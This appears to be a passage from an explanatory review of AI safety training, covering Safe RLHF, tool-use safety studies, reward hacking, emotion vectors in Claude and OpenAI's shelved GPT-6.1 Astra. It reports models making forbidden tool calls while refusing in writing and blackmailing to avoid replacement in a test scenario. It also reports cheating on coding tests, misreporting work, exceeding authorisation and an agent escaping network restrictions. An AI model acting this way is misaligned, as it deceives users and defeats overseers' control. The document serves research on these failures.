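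Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable one. This agrees with Ramirez and colleagues' case for stated limits, although a finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap. (Dai and colleagues call the fixed version "reward shaping", though it isn't the potential-based kind.)

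The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. Dai and colleagues don't explain the drop. The prompts from the searches were probably harder to judge, and the language model may also have moved towards responses that the cost model misjudged, as agents do when they exploit a danger predictor's errors.

### What has followed Safe RLHF

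Several successors keep the separate reward and cost but replace the limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them, both by Chittepu and colleagues. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder for many harmless responses to offset a few very harmful ones.

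Other work changes the training procedure. SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, 2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also take in images. It divides the combined training signal by 1 + μ, where μ is the multiplier on the cost, so a large μ shifts the balance towards safety without making the updates huge. At μ = 9, for example, the cost has 90% of the weight.

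*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty can avoid the failure of Dai and colleagues' fixed weights by applying only to risk above a limit. In Ramirez and colleagues' angle problem, no weight on the whole risk selects the correct answer of 30°, but a penalty of twice the risk above 0.5 does. The total is then lowest at 30°, where it is 0.87, compared with 1.00 at both 0° and 90°.

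*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes a method that applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model generates its response. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so no retraining is needed. Like a blocker, however, the method gives the model no learned aversion to unsafe behaviour.

### From refusing to acting

A model that learns only from written answers can learn to write refusals without learning to avoid the action, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models' actions match their written refusals. They gave six models mock tools for work in fields such as finance, medicine and law, then asked for data the models should not retrieve. Most of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round safety training.

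Fixed rules checked each tool call, and a separate test looked for refusals in the model's final message. Each request ran under three system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer: one neutral, one telling the model to check that an action was authorised, and one telling it to use tools freely. The first three columns of figures show how often the model made no forbidden call. The last shows how often it refused in writing but still made a forbidden call.

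| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | No forbidden call: told to check | No forbidden call: told to use tools | Refused but made a forbidden call: told to use tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 9% |
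| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 8% |

When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases (79%) where it refused in writing. Claude did so in 7% of its written refusals. In some of GPT-5.2's runs, the written answer replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" while the tool call contained the real values. Telling the models to check first helped all six, but there were still 219 cases where a model refused in writing but made a forbidden call, about half of them in the legal scenarios.

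Much of Claude's lead comes from runs in which it didn't use the tools at all. Such runs count as safe, as standing still did for the agent on the pavement. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, 11% to 24% had no forbidden call, depending on the model. DeepSeek did better, oddly, when told to use tools, because it then made fewer calls of every kind.

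#### How far the refusals and actions really conflict

The "refused but acted" category covers models that refuse while acting, but it can also include models that request the data, see what comes back and only then refuse. This is because the refusal test looks at the message the model writes after its last tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that the order of events doesn't always reveal what happened. A refusal after the call is still a failure, because the warning arrives one step too late, as it did in Cart-Pole and CoinRun.

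The pooled figures also include the third of runs in which software blocked forbidden calls and told the model so. In these runs, a model that tried to get the data and then reported that it couldn't provide the data might count as having refused. Separate figures for the other two-thirds would show how much this inflates the gap.

Blocking had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the test could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 percentage points. Blocking did reduce how often personal data appeared in the answers. The models weren't learning during the test, so a blocked call could affect only the rest of that conversation. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent, in contrast, received a penalty for each blocked action and learned from it.

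One transcript shows how a model can come to rely on a blocker. In its written reasoning, Claude identified a jailbreak and listed reasons not to comply. It then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the attempt in that run. By a rough keyword count, Claude acknowledged the risk before going ahead in 222 of its 254 unsafe transcripts.

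#### Does training on refusals carry over?

*Mind the GAP* compares finished models, so it can't show which part of their training failed to carry over. Two papers from October 2026 come closer to identifying the cause.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared five models' answers in chat with their tool calls, using 2,304 prompts. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safe its tool calls were. In some cases, a model made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. The paper also measured the internal signal that accompanies refusals in chat. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call.

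In four of the five models, restoring the weak signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls, mostly by removing the call instead of replacing it with a safe one. Access to tools therefore seems to make models less safe in some way besides the weak signal.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on plain written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, and tested them on 296 harmful behaviours that the training had not covered. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the refusals carried over to tool calls and the models kept the harmless behaviour that was tested. Other runs were inconclusive, and each result rests on a single training run. Refusals can therefore carry over to tool calls, but developers cannot rely on it. The models were also trained on examples of refusal, and a penalty might carry over better or worse.

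### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

A language model can also exploit flaws in its grader, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model writing a program might find a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the grader rewards the shortcut, further training makes the model more likely to use it again.

It is less clear how far the damage spreads. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that humans should be enslaved. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported strong and consistent misalignment of this broader kind after combining reinforcement learning in the company's real coding environments with synthetic document fine-tuning (training on artificially generated texts).

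*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder outcome from reinforcement learning alone. Its model learned tricks that depended on the context and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. The artificial documents may explain the difference, but so could other differences between the two set-ups. Both outcomes are a problem for designers who rely on penalties. If cheating leads to broader misalignment, a gap in the grader can affect behaviour that the grader doesn't assess. Even without broader misalignment, a model can carry its tricks into new environments, where another grader has to detect them.

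### Fear-like states inside Claude

Everything so far concerns signals that developers apply from outside. Researchers at Anthropic looked inside a model for representations of emotions, including fear. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded the activity of its artificial neurons, and computed for each emotion

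v = average activity on stories about that emotion − average activity across all the emotions.

They then removed from each v the main patterns of variation that also appear in emotionally neutral text. The result is an "emotion vector", and they can measure how strongly the model's activity points along it at any moment.

The vector for "afraid" behaves somewhat like a danger predictor. In one test, a user mentions having taken some Tylenol, and only the dose changes. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, activity along the "afraid" vector rises and activity along the "calm" vector falls.

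To find out whether such vectors affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a vector to its activity while it runs. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, gives the results:

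- Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so.
- Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it.
- Reducing "nervous" raised the rate.
- A moderate increase in "angry" raised the rate, but with a large one the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

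In a second set of experiments, the model had to write programs to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. Steering towards "desperate" again increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

The result for "nervous" comes closest to showing fear restraining unsafe behaviour. Anthropic suggests that removing the model's hesitation emboldened it. More nervousness wouldn't necessarily make the model safer, since the result for "angry" shows that a larger push can produce a different kind of behaviour.

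#### Why this is not a training penalty

A training penalty changes the model's weights, so its effect can last after training ends. An emotion vector describes activity while the model runs. Steering with it leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the steering stops. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood. Anthropic traces them mainly to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text that people wrote, although later training alters when they become active.

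The two also differ in direction. A penalty always counts against the behaviour that triggers it. A state that resembles a negative emotion can push either way, and desperation made both blackmail and cheating more common. Training a model to be more "afraid" would therefore be a poor substitute for penalising what it does. (Anthropic makes no claim that the model feels anything.)

Developers could still monitor the vectors during training or use, as Anthropic suggests, and check the model's output more closely when activity linked to desperation or panic spikes. Anthropic warns against training a model to suppress emotional expression, which might teach it to mask the underlying state. In some of the coding tests, steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Penalising a model's visible reasoning can likewise hide a fault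 without removing it. OpenAI keeps its graders from seeing that reasoning, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, did not always accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, did not name in the coverage.

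The faults were in how the model acted on its own and how it reported its work, which tests of refusal in chat don't measure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it work through obstacles.

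Dai and colleagues tried to manage the same kind of tension with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, but the resemblance doesn't show what went wrong here. It is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI used a penalty for exceeding authorisation and, if so, whether it was too small, missed the behaviour or failed to carry over from training. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause of the regression.

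Another OpenAI agent had got through a gap in its network restrictions, and the company responded by pausing training, evaluation and other work involving tools for its most capable models. Stronger barriers can address that kind of escape, but a model can misreport its work or exceed its instructions without leaving the systems it has permission to use.
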